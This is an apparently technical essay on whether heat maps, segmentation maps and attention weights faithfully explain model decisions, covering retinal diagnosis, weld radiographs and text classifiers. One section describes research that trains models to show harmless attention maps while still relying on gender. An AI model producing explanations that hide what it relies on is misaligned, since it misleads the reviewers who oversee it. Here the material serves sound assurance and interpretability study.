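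The goal for the right method includes the claim that the structure and the map "allow clinicians to understand decisions". Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024) tested a similar claim with the same system in *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*. Thirty optometrists at Moorfields each diagnosed ten cases without any AI output, ten with the system's diagnosis probabilities, and ten with both the probabilities and a coloured tissue map over every slice. The researchers deliberately included many cases in which the system's diagnosis was wrong or ambiguous.

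| What the optometrists saw | Agreed with the reference diagnosis |
|---|---|
| No AI output | 242 of 300 (81%) |
| AI diagnosis | 224 of 300 (75%) |
| AI diagnosis and tissue map | 204 of 300 (68%) |

When the system's diagnosis was right, the optometrists gave the right answer 199 times out of 210 without the map and 174 times out of 210 with it, so the system's mistakes do not explain the drop between the last two rows. Yet the optometrists reported more trust in the system when they had the map.

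In one case, the system correctly gave a diagnosis of "normal", but the map had small patches marked as epiretinal membrane, and seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed that condition. In another, the system correctly diagnosed the dry form of macular degeneration, but the map had pockets of fluid marked on it, and 11 optometrists diagnosed the wet form, which needs urgent referral. Carmichael and colleagues trace such conflicts to the training data. The people who coloured the scans were told to mark any trace of an abnormality, but the labels for the second network recorded what clinicians considered significant. The second network could therefore learn to disregard a faint membrane, but the optometrists could not see this from the map.

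These results count against the claim that the map lets clinicians understand decisions, though less heavily than the percentages suggest. Each format was tested on different cases. The researchers matched the three sets for diagnosis and difficulty, but a few awkward cases in the third set could account for part of the drop. Some of the "wrong" answers were also defensible, because a trace of membrane was visible. The optometrists were new to the system and had only basic training in it, and they saw an average of the five maps, which is not exactly what the second network received. Hard cases would also be much rarer in ordinary use. The claim still needs evidence of this kind, which a circle labelled "Segmentation map" does not provide.

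### Information that the colours do not show

Research on concept bottlenecks raises a different objection. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of human-named concepts, then predicts its answer from those alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues did this with knee X-rays in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), predicting the severity of arthritis from concepts such as bone spurs. The retinal system has the same form, with a labelled map in place of a list of concepts.

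However, an intermediate output can carry information beyond its human-readable meaning. Researchers call this leakage. For example, a network might output a probability of 0.81 for bone spurs in one X-ray and 0.84 in another. A doctor would take both to mean "probably present", but the next network can use the difference, which might reflect the patient's age or the hospital's X-ray machine. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their first network estimated only whether a handwritten digit was a 4 or a 5. A second network used those estimates to tell odd digits from even ones better than chance, even though none of the digits was a 4 or a 5.

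If the retinal map leaks information that its tissue classes omit, it is still the second network's only input, and the equations above still hold. But a clinician who sees "fluid here, drusen there" would be missing part of what determined the referral. The equal error rates with and without the map cannot show whether it leaks, because we would expect them both if the tissue classes contain everything relevant and if the map leaks the rest.

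The system's design closes the most obvious route for leakage, because the second network receives one definite class for each point and no probabilities, which could carry extra information. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez also use definite yes-or-no concepts to prevent leakage. This can reduce accuracy when the concepts are incomplete, so they add a separate, explicit channel for the missing information. The order of training also helps. De Fauw and colleagues trained the first network only to match the ophthalmologists' colouring, so training did not reward it for encoding clues about the diagnosis.

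Leakage could still happen by accident, through the shapes on the map. The shrunken map has 300 × 350 × 43 points, about 4.5 million, each assigned one of 15 classes. Each point can carry up to log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits, so a map can hold at most about 2 megabytes. Real maps hold far less because neighbouring points usually share a class, but still more than a short list of yes-or-no concepts, which holds only a few bytes. A cloudy lens, for instance, might blur the scan and make the first network draw ragged borders. If cloudy lenses were more common with one disease, the second network could learn to use the raggedness, which a clinician would dismiss as noise.

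The experiment with the other scanner is some evidence against this. The second network worked well on maps from a retrained first network with a somewhat different design, although it had never been given that network's output before. A clue that depended on quirks of the original network would probably have been lost in the change, but clues from the ophthalmologists' style of colouring, or from blur that affects both scanners, could have remained.

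More recent work tries to measure leakage directly. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini and colleagues propose two scores. One concerns how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do, and the other how much more they reveal about each other. In outline, the first compares two quantities of mutual information, a measure of how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

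$$I(\hat{c};\, y) - I(c;\, y)$$

Here *ĉ* stands for the predicted concepts, *c* for the true ones and *y* for the correct answer. Applying this to the retinal system would require true maps of whole scans, but the ophthalmologists coloured only three to five slices of each. De Fauw and colleagues estimated that hand-colouring the first training set took about as much work as colouring 21 complete scans, so colouring a few dozen in full would be laborious but feasible. If the second network made clearly worse referrals from accurate hand-coloured maps than from the machine's maps of the same eyes, leakage would be a likely explanation.

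An assessor can also edit a map and run the second network again. In the case where seven optometrists diagnosed a membrane, she could enlarge the marked patch step by step to find how large it must be to change the second network's diagnosis. She could smooth the ragged borders on other maps and see whether any referral changed. Each result would give her a specific claim for the goal above the circle, such as "Smoothing the tissue borders changed none of the 200 referrals tested."

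## A heat map of a weld radiograph

Most heat maps, unlike the retinal system's tissue map, play no part in the model's answer. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) presents two such maps as evidence about a model that inspects welds. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the UK rule that an operator must keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. Three of the five authors list the Health and Safety Executive, the UK's workplace safety regulator, among their affiliations.

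### The classifier and its test results

Inspectors use radiographs, which are X-ray images, to look for flaws inside welds. In a defect called lack of penetration, the molten metal did not fill the joint, so more X-rays pass through and leave a dark line on the image. Di Francesco and colleagues trained a convolutional neural network, which scans images with small filters, to sort radiographs into four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (small gas cavities) and lack of penetration.

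The network classified 231 of 246 test radiographs correctly. It identified all 60 cases of lack of penetration, 62 of 64 cracked welds and 37 of 45 porous ones, and it labelled nine defective welds as sound. The team produced a gradient map and a Grad-CAM map for one radiograph correctly classified as lack of penetration. Both maps highlighted the dark line. The team calls this match "evidence towards the model's valid decision process". They add that a mismatch would suggest either a feature that engineers had not thought of or a model that will generalise poorly.

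The paper's risk estimate comes from the test counts and a table of costs, not from the maps. Even after 60 correct answers out of 60, the team's Bayesian calculation gives a 1 in 64 chance that the network will call such a weld sound. Their figures imply an average cost of about £97,500 for the resulting failure, so this chance alone adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each radiograph with that defect.

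Unlike the counts, a map could still give a reason to expect similar results on radiographs that differ from those in the test set. A network that detects missing metal should perform better on images from a new X-ray machine than one that has learned some quirk of the old machine's images. To give that reason, the map would have to show which of these the network does.

### How to compute the two maps

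Write *z* for the radiograph, *z*ᵢⱼ for the brightness of the pixel in row *i* and column *j*, and *S*_c(*z*) for the probability the network gives to class *c*. The gradient map assigns each pixel the score

$$M_{i,j} = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(z)}{\partial z_{i,j}}\right|$$

The fraction is a partial derivative, the rate at which the probability changes when one pixel gets slightly brighter and the others stay the same. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 lowers the probability by 0.002, the pixel scores 0.2. The vertical bars remove the minus sign, so the map does not show whether brightening the pixel makes the class more or less likely. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, note that maps from raw gradients are often too noisy to read easily, which led researchers to look for smoother ones.

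Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, became the standard alternative. It works on the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Each filter *k* in that layer produces a coarse grid of numbers, *A*ᵏ, which records how strongly the filter responds at each position. The method first gives each filter a weight, by averaging the gradient of the class score over all *Z* positions in its grid:

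$$\alpha_c^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the grids in proportion to their weights, replaces negative totals with zero, and stretches the result over the image:

$$\text{map} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_c^k A^k\right)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one filter responds to dark horizontal lines and has a weight of 0.5, and a second responds to film grain and has a weight of −0.2. On the dark line, the first filter's value is 4 and the second's is 1, which gives 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. In the grainy background, the values are 0 and 3, which gives −0.6. The method replaces this negative value with zero, so the background disappears from the map even though the grain lowers the score for this class.

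*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) points out that the averaging step also discards information about position. The grids are coarse too. In a common design, the last layer has 7 by 7 positions for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so each position covers a square 32 pixels wide. A Grad-CAM map at that resolution could not separate a thin dark line from the metal on either side.

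### Three sentences for one map

An author who wants to cite the weld maps could put them into words in at least three ways:

1. The score for "lack of penetration" is most sensitive to small changes in the pixels along the dark line.
2. The model used the missing weld metal to classify the radiograph.
3. The model would ignore everything else in the radiograph.

The gradient calculation supports only the first sentence, which is a modest claim about one radiograph and very small changes. For the Grad-CAM map, the corresponding sentence would be that the weighted filter responses are highest around the line.

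The second sentence claims more than the first because it replaces "sensitive to" with "used" and pixels with missing metal. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the second replacement using a picture of a bird, where a map may highlight the beak without showing whether the model has learned "beak" or just "bright area". A network that responds to any dark horizontal line would produce the same weld map, but it would also report a scratch on the film as a defect. A network can also use a feature without being sensitive to small changes in it. If two signs of a defect are each enough to make the network fully confident, slightly weakening one of them changes nothing, so both score close to zero although the network uses both.

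A safety engineer would most like to establish the third sentence, because it would rule out every shortcut at once. But low scores can add up. Suppose the line covers 2,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, and each of its pixels scores ten times as high as each pixel elsewhere. On the map, the line would look bright and the background dark. Yet the other 48,176 pixels would together score about 2.4 times as much as the line, so tiny changes spread across the background could move the probability more than changes of the same size along the line.

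Di Francesco and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears more directly on the second sentence. They changed the pixels of the same radiograph step by step, each time in the direction that made "no anomaly" more likely, until the network gave that answer. Some of the changes lined up with the dark regions where metal was missing. The experiment shows that the answer changes when the image does. However, the program could alter any pixel, so small changes elsewhere may have contributed to the new answer. A cleaner test would be to paint over the dark line with the grey of the surrounding metal and leave every other pixel alone. Pasting the line into a radiograph of a sound weld would test whether the line makes the network report an anomaly.

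### Randomising the model

In the best-known test of heat maps, researchers ruin the model and check whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced a trained network's weights, the values it had learned, with random ones, working back from the output layer towards the input and producing a new map at each stage. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This network could only guess on new images, so a map that explains how images relate to their labels should look different from the one for a network trained on the correct labels.

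Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Two other methods gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible in their maps after several stages of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost at once.

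The comparison with edge detectors matters for welds because missing metal appears as a dark line with sharp edges, which an edge detector would also highlight. An engineer who expects to see the line highlighted could therefore be satisfied by a picture that does not depend on the classifier. The two methods in the weld paper passed randomisation tests in 2018 on other networks and images, but Di Francesco and colleagues do not report such a test on their own classifier.

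Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the test's results depend on the choice of images. Images in the standard collections usually have one object in the middle. A trained network and a random one may both respond to that object, so similar maps do not prove that the method does not depend on the model. They built tasks in which the right map was known and would differ from a random network's. In one, each image showed two things side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Maps for the untrained networks highlighted both halves. For the trained network, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the half that determined the label, so guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, now passed. They concluded that the test, even when done carefully, may be too easy to pass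 to separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the way the test compares maps. One common measure of similarity contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where *σ*_AB is the covariance of the two maps, which measures how far they rise and fall together, *σ*²_A and *σ*²_B are their variances, and *C*₂ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, which brings the whole factor close to zero. The test then registers a large change and awards a good score to a method that explains nothing. Gradient maps are noisy, so part of their success in 2018 may have come from the noise.

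Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising a network from the output backwards leaves much of it working. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. The researchers also covered parts of images with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation predicted these effects better than plain gradients did, which reversed the ranking from the randomisation test.

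The randomisation test is still useful for its original, limited purpose, which is to rule out maps that do not depend on the model and so cannot explain it. A map that passes may still be wrong. Yona and Greenfeld's two-object images suggest a better version of the test for the weld classifier. An assessor could take radiographs that show both a line of missing metal and an equally dark scratch, and check whether the trained network's map highlights only the missing metal.

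### Deleting the highlighted pixels

Recent papers more often test maps by deletion. A program removes pixels from the image in order of their scores, highest first, and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. Papers usually summarise the result as the area under the curve of confidence against the share of pixels removed, where a smaller area means a faster fall. The insertion test instead restores pixels to an empty image in the same order, and a larger area is better.

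*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports both measures, averaged over 200 test images, for a network that recognises hand signs.

| Order of pixels | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

Grad-CAM++ is a later variant of Grad-CAM, and here its maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps spread over the whole hand and slightly beyond. The tighter maps were less faithful on every measure, although a reader choosing by eye would probably have preferred them. When the network was given only the highlighted region, its confidence dropped by an average of 97 per cent for Grad-CAM++ and 54 per cent for Grad-CAM. Even the Grad-CAM maps therefore left out image content that the network relied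 on, which is strong evidence against any claim that "the model would ignore everything else".

The paper treats the gap between Grad-CAM and random deletion as confirmation that the network relies on the highlighted region, which is a little too strong. Random deletion scatters small holes over the image, whereas deletion guided by the Grad-CAM map removes the hand in one piece, and almost any network would struggle to read a sign without the hand. A harder comparison would remove a compact region of the same size next to the highlighted one.

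Deletion also produces images unlike any in the network's training data, and its confidence may fall simply because they are unfamiliar. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, warns that the results depend on how large the removed pieces are, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. The paper defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Deleting the high-scoring pixels mainly checks whether the highlighted regions matter. To check that no influential region is missing, the tester has to alter the regions the map left dark.

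Some developers now routinely run several such tests. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a paper on a crop-disease classifier, states that a plausible-looking map "is not itself evidence of faithfulness". Its evaluation includes deletion and insertion tests and a randomisation test, in which the Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform once the last part of the network was randomised. By comparison, two matching maps of a single weld radiograph are weak evidence, and the extra tests would need no new radiographs.

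### Agreement with experts and unknown shortcuts

Di Francesco and colleagues judged their maps by whether they agreed with what an engineer would look at. Saporta, Gui and colleagues measured this kind of agreement in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). They compared radiologists' outlines of the signs of disease with heat maps from seven methods, and used other radiologists' outlines as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally located disease best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest when the sign was small or had a complicated shape, and Grad-CAM did better when the model was more confident.

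A long, straight defect in a class where the network made no errors is therefore close to the easiest case for a heat map. Porosity would be harder, because gas cavities are small and scattered. An explanation would also be most useful for porosity, since seven of the nine defective welds that the network classified as sound were porous.

A heat map that matches the radiologist's outline is not necessarily faithful to the model, since the method may simply mark edges in the image. A map that misses the outline may still be accurate, because the model may be relying on the wrong part of the image. To tell whether a method's maps are faithful, an assessor needs to test it on a model for which the image features it relies on are already known.

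Researchers have built such models to study shortcuts, features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but not in general. In 2019, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used heat maps to discover that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a source tag in the corner of the photographs. But such a tag is easy to see, and anyone who finds it highlighted knows that something is wrong.

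Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested less favourable cases in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022). They planted artificial signals in training images and trained models that verifiably relied on them. Explanations were ineffective at revealing this reliance to users who did not know what to look for, especially when the signal had no visible location, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes highlighted a planted signal when the model did not rely on it.

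Weld images could contain both kinds of shortcut. If every radiograph with missing metal carried the same identification letters, a map might highlight the letters, and an engineer would notice. If those radiographs were slightly darker overall because of a different exposure, the signal would be spread across every pixel. The map could not show it as a distinct region, and the sharp line might still stand out.

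### How inputs combine

A heat map gives each part of the input one number, so it can't show how the parts work together. Let *x* and *y* be the darkness of the left and right halves of the line in the radiograph, each from 0 to 1. Suppose one network calculates its score for "lack of penetration" as *xy*, and another as (*x*² + *y*²)/2. When both halves are fully dark, both networks give a score of 1 and have a gradient of 1 for each half, so their gradient maps are identical. On a weld where only the left half lacks metal (*x* = 1, *y* = 0), the first network's score is 0 and the second's is 0.5. The first network would miss this defect, and an inspector could not have predicted that from the original map.

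Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, studied this problem with data that follow known logical rules. Their inputs feed into AND gates, which need every input to be positive, OR gates, which need at least one, and XOR gates, which they define as needing exactly one. A final gate combines the results into a yes or no. Other inputs never affect the answer. The simplest version has eight inputs with two possible values each, so the researchers could go through all 256 cases and list every set of inputs that is enough to determine the answer. They concentrated on networks that classified every test case correctly, and applied 12 saliency methods, including Grad-CAM but not the plain gradient.

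An input that the network's answer depends on should at least score higher than one that has no effect. Each of the 12 methods broke this rule in some cases, and a reader of those maps would have dismissed an input that affected the answer.

Schwenke and Atzmueller then hid the low-scoring inputs and trained new networks on what was left. Some of the new networks did better than the remaining inputs should have allowed. In some cases they gave different answers for the same relevant inputs, depending on which irrelevant inputs were still visible. The order of the scores had therefore carried information about the answer that no one could read off the map. Several methods rarely leaked information this way on the simpler tasks, but all of them did so consistently on the hardest XOR task.

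The networks were small and the data artificial, so the failure rates may not carry over to radiographs. But the maps were misleading even though the networks had learned the task and the right answer was known. This weakens the excuse that a map is unclear because real images are too complicated for anyone to know the right answer.

### How far a match should move an assessor

With these findings, an assessor can make a rough estimate of what the weld map is worth. The claim is that the network classifies by the missing metal, and the counterclaim is that it mainly uses something else. She starts at even odds. If the claim is true, she gives the map a 0.9 chance of highlighting the line, allowing for some noise. If it is false, she still gives it a 0.6 chance, because the line is the most prominent edge in the image and a network with another main habit may respond to it too. All these numbers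 are invented. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.6} = 1.5$$

so odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, and her confidence rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

A mismatch would have changed her confidence more. Its probability is 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, a ratio of 0.25, which would have cut her confidence to 20 per cent. On these numbers, the map is more useful for detecting a problem than for ruling one out. This fits *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). They recommend such methods for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but consider them insufficient alone when someone needs an explanation of the internal computation.

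The second map adds less evidence than it seems to. If the gradient map and the Grad-CAM map were independent, two matches would give a ratio of 2.25 and a confidence of 69 per cent. But both maps come from the same network and radiograph, and whatever makes one highlight a prominent line probably affects the other. If the second match was almost certain after the first under both hypotheses, her confidence should stay close to 60 per cent.

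The choice of radiograph matters even more. Suppose an author looks at maps for five radiographs and publishes the best one. If the five results are independent, the chance of at least one match is nearly 1 when the claim is true, and 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 0.99, when it is false. The published match is then almost no evidence for the claim. Di Francesco and colleagues warn against "cherry picked" instances when they discuss how to measure a model's performance, and the same warning applies to maps.

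To go from even odds to 95 per cent confidence using the map alone, the assessor would need a likelihood ratio of 19. If the chance of a match is 0.9 when the claim is true, it would have to be below 0.05 when the counterclaim is true. As with the mushroom app, she could estimate that second chance from classifiers trained to follow known rules. She could also skip the map, paint over the line in all 60 radiographs with missing metal, and count how many the network still classifies as defective.

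## Attention maps from text classifiers

Unlike the weld maps, an attention map displays weights the model itself uses to compute its answer, so it looks like more direct evidence. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, an essay about explanations in assurance cases, describes these weights as "genuine model internals" with an ambiguous meaning. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a text classifier's decisions.

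### Queries, keys and weights

Suppose a classifier has to label the film review "Dull plot, brilliant acting" as positive or negative. Part of the network, the encoder, turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers. The attention calculation then has five steps:

1. The model derives a key and a value from each word's vector. The key affects how much weight the word gets, and the value is what the model will multiply by that weight.
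2. It compares every key with another vector, the query. A simple classifier can use one fixed query learned in training, while a language model computes a new query for each word.
3. The comparison gives each word a score.
4. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
5. The model multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

In symbols, with *q* for the query, *k*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ for the key and value of word *j*, and *d* for the length of the key:

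$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

Real values are vectors too, but single numbers are enough for an invented example in which a total above zero means "positive".

| Word | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 1.79 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| plot | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| brilliant | 0.69 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
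| acting | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.2, so the classifier answers "positive". The attention map shades "dull" darkest, although that word counts against the answer.

Each such calculation is called a head, and most modern models run many heads in each of many layers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) lists model sizes that imply 144 maps per text for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and 672 for the 3-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2. An author who prints one map has selected a head or averaged several.

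A map therefore records how one head in one layer weighted the vectors at each position while computing one result. Captions usually go further and present the map as showing which words the model relied on. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) calls the weights a "direct indication" of what is most important to the model, though it also urges extreme care in drawing conclusions from them. To conclude from the weight on "dull" that the model relied on that word, a reader has to assume that the vector at that position still represents only that word, but encoders usually mix in information from neighbouring words. The reader also has to assume that a larger weight means a larger effect. This fails even in the table, where "brilliant" has a third of the weight of "dull" but moves the total further.

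### Different maps with the same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the usual caption on film reviews, tweets, news, medical records, question answering and logical inference between sentences. Most of their results concern BiLSTMs, networks that read a text word by word in both directions, carrying information from each word to the next.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, as in the weld maps, and the change in the prediction after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For BiLSTMs, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task and class. For a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.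 This difference suggests that much of the disagreement arises because BiLSTMs mix information between words before the attention step. Jain and Wallace concede that neither comparison measure is a ground truth for word importance, and that τ may be artificially low for texts with many irrelevant words.

They then left the rest of the trained model alone and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely affected the prediction, even when one word had originally received most of the weight. They also searched for weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ as different as possible from the original α that kept the prediction ŷ almost the same:

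$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

The limit of 0.01 applied to the text classifiers, and question answering had a looser limit of 0.05. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical maps and about 0.69 for maps that put all their weight on different words. The search often found alternative maps with a JSD close to this maximum. In one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the model gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive with both maps.

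In the invented review, for example, weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 also give a total of 0.2 (−0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2), but "plot" is now the darkest word on the map. The prediction determines only the total, which many combinations of weights can produce.

The one clear exception was medical records that indicated diabetes. Changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction for these records, probably because a few words in them are decisive. An attention map may therefore be more informative for some tasks than for others, or even for one of two answers to the same task.

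### What counts as an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients and deletion but objected to the search for alternative weights. The model computes its attention weights with parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model, so weights inserted by hand do not belong to any trained model. Jain and Wallace had also searched separately for each text. Film reviews in their data average 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights on average while preserving a single output.

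Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They trained models that had to weight all words equally. On one set of news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. A map of the learned weights can hardly explain success on a task that does not need them. On diabetes records, by contrast, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
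- **Different starting points.** They trained eight copies of the model from different random starting values. For records without diabetes, the maps already varied a lot between copies, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.
- **Borrowed weights.** They gave the trained model's weights to a simpler network that looks at each word in isolation.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole new model to imitate the original's predictions on every text while producing different maps.

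The adversary partly succeeded. On IMDb film reviews, one such model matched the original's accuracy, while its attention maps differed from the original's by an average JSD of 0.405. But pushing the maps further apart usually reduced the agreement between the models' predictions, so Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier search had made the weights seem much easier to change than they are.

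They also tried more extreme adversarial weights in the simpler network, which gave these F1 scores:

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

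The original weights helped most on three of the four tasks, so they pick out words useful for the task. But a safety case would need to show whether the original model used those words, and another network's success with the weights cannot establish that.

Much of the dispute depends on the meaning of "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, which need only make sense to a person. Several plausible explanations can coexist, so finding a second map does not discredit the first. They agree that the alternative maps "should provide pause" to anyone who wants the one faithful explanation. Safety cases depend on faithfulness, and the two papers disagree less about that than their titles suggest.

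Later work narrowed the result without reversing it. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that a very different map might reflect another legitimate way to solve the task, and that nobody can tell whether it does without knowing which explanations are plausible for the data. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that on question answering and inference tasks, the trained adversary failed to produce different maps. The evidence that a model's maps can change while its predictions stay the same is therefore strongest for classification.

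### Models trained to show harmless maps

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed that a developer can deliberately produce a misleading attention map. They trained models to put almost no attention on chosen words while still using the information in them. One BiLSTM classified the subjects of short biographies as surgeons or other physicians. The researchers had selected the data so that gender helped predict the profession.

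An ordinary version of this network put about 50 per cent of its attention on words such as "Ms." and "he", and was right 96.4 per cent of the time. The altered version put less than 0.1 per cent on them, with no loss of accuracy. A network trained on biographies without gender words was right only 93.3 per cent of the time. On a sentiment task, however, two of the simpler networks lost much of their accuracy when altered.

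Three graduate students then looked at 50 predictions with each kind of map and judged whether gender had influenced them. They answered yes for 66 per cent of the predictions with the ordinary maps and for none with the altered maps. They rated the altered maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4.

An attention weight near zero is weak evidence that a model ignores a word. In a follow-up experiment, Pruthi and colleagues took altered networks that identified a person's gender from pronouns and set the remaining attention weights on the pronouns to exactly zero. The BiLSTM was still right more than 99 per cent of the time because information about the pronouns had already reached neighbouring positions. Accuracy fell to about 50 per cent in a network that did not mix information between positions. A reviewer therefore needs to know how a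 model processes words before the attention step, which the map does not show.

Most developers don't want to deceive anyone, but ordinary training can also produce a network that spreads information between positions. An outside reviewer who has only the attention map cannot tell whether it has been doctored.

### The direction of a word's influence

Softmax produces only positive weights, so an attention map cannot distinguish a word that supports the answer from one that opposes it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this matters. They took the word or image region with the largest weight, *x*\*, removed it, and calculated the change in the model's confidence in its original answer ŷ:

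$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If Δ*C* is positive, removing the word lowered the confidence, so the word had supported the answer. If it is negative, the word had been holding the confidence down, which is a violation under the test. Removing "dull" from the invented review leaves weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the total rises from 0.2 to 2, so that map fails the test.

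Liu and colleagues averaged results over three ways of removing a word, because deleting words, like deleting pixels, can produce an input unfamiliar to the model. They also tested transformers, the architecture of today's language models, on questions about pictures.

| Source of the weights | Violations, other networks | Violations, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 42.5% | 46.8% |
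| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention multiplied by its gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

For transformers, raw attention was barely better than random numbers at picking a region that supported the answer. It was better at indicating the size of each region's effect, with a rank correlation of 0.36 between weight and effect size, compared with zero for random numbers. A dark patch on such a map is therefore some evidence that the region affects the answer, but almost no evidence that it supports the answer.

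*Every Explanation Is a Simplification* summarises these results as violation rates of 28 to 48 per cent for raw attention. The lower figure matches one set of news articles, but the higher one does not appear in the paper's text or tables, although it may come from a chart. The essay also puts the rate for gradient-weighted attention in single digits, which is true of the average for the older networks but not for transformers. Someone assessing a language model should use the transformer column. The test covers only the top-weighted item, and lower-ranked items more often had the expected sign.

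### Attention in language and vision-language models

Most of the evidence so far concerns small classifiers, but work from 2026 on larger models gives similar reasons for caution. Dangal and Shakya studied language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters, still far smaller than frontier systems. They added a constant to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax, which increased the attention on those words by 16 to 24 per cent. The models' predictions hardly changed, although there were preliminary signs that they got worse in the largest model. Adding commas at clause boundaries improved some predictions, which suggests that such words matter even though extra attention to them made little difference. However, Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only over short distances and measured its effects over longer ones.

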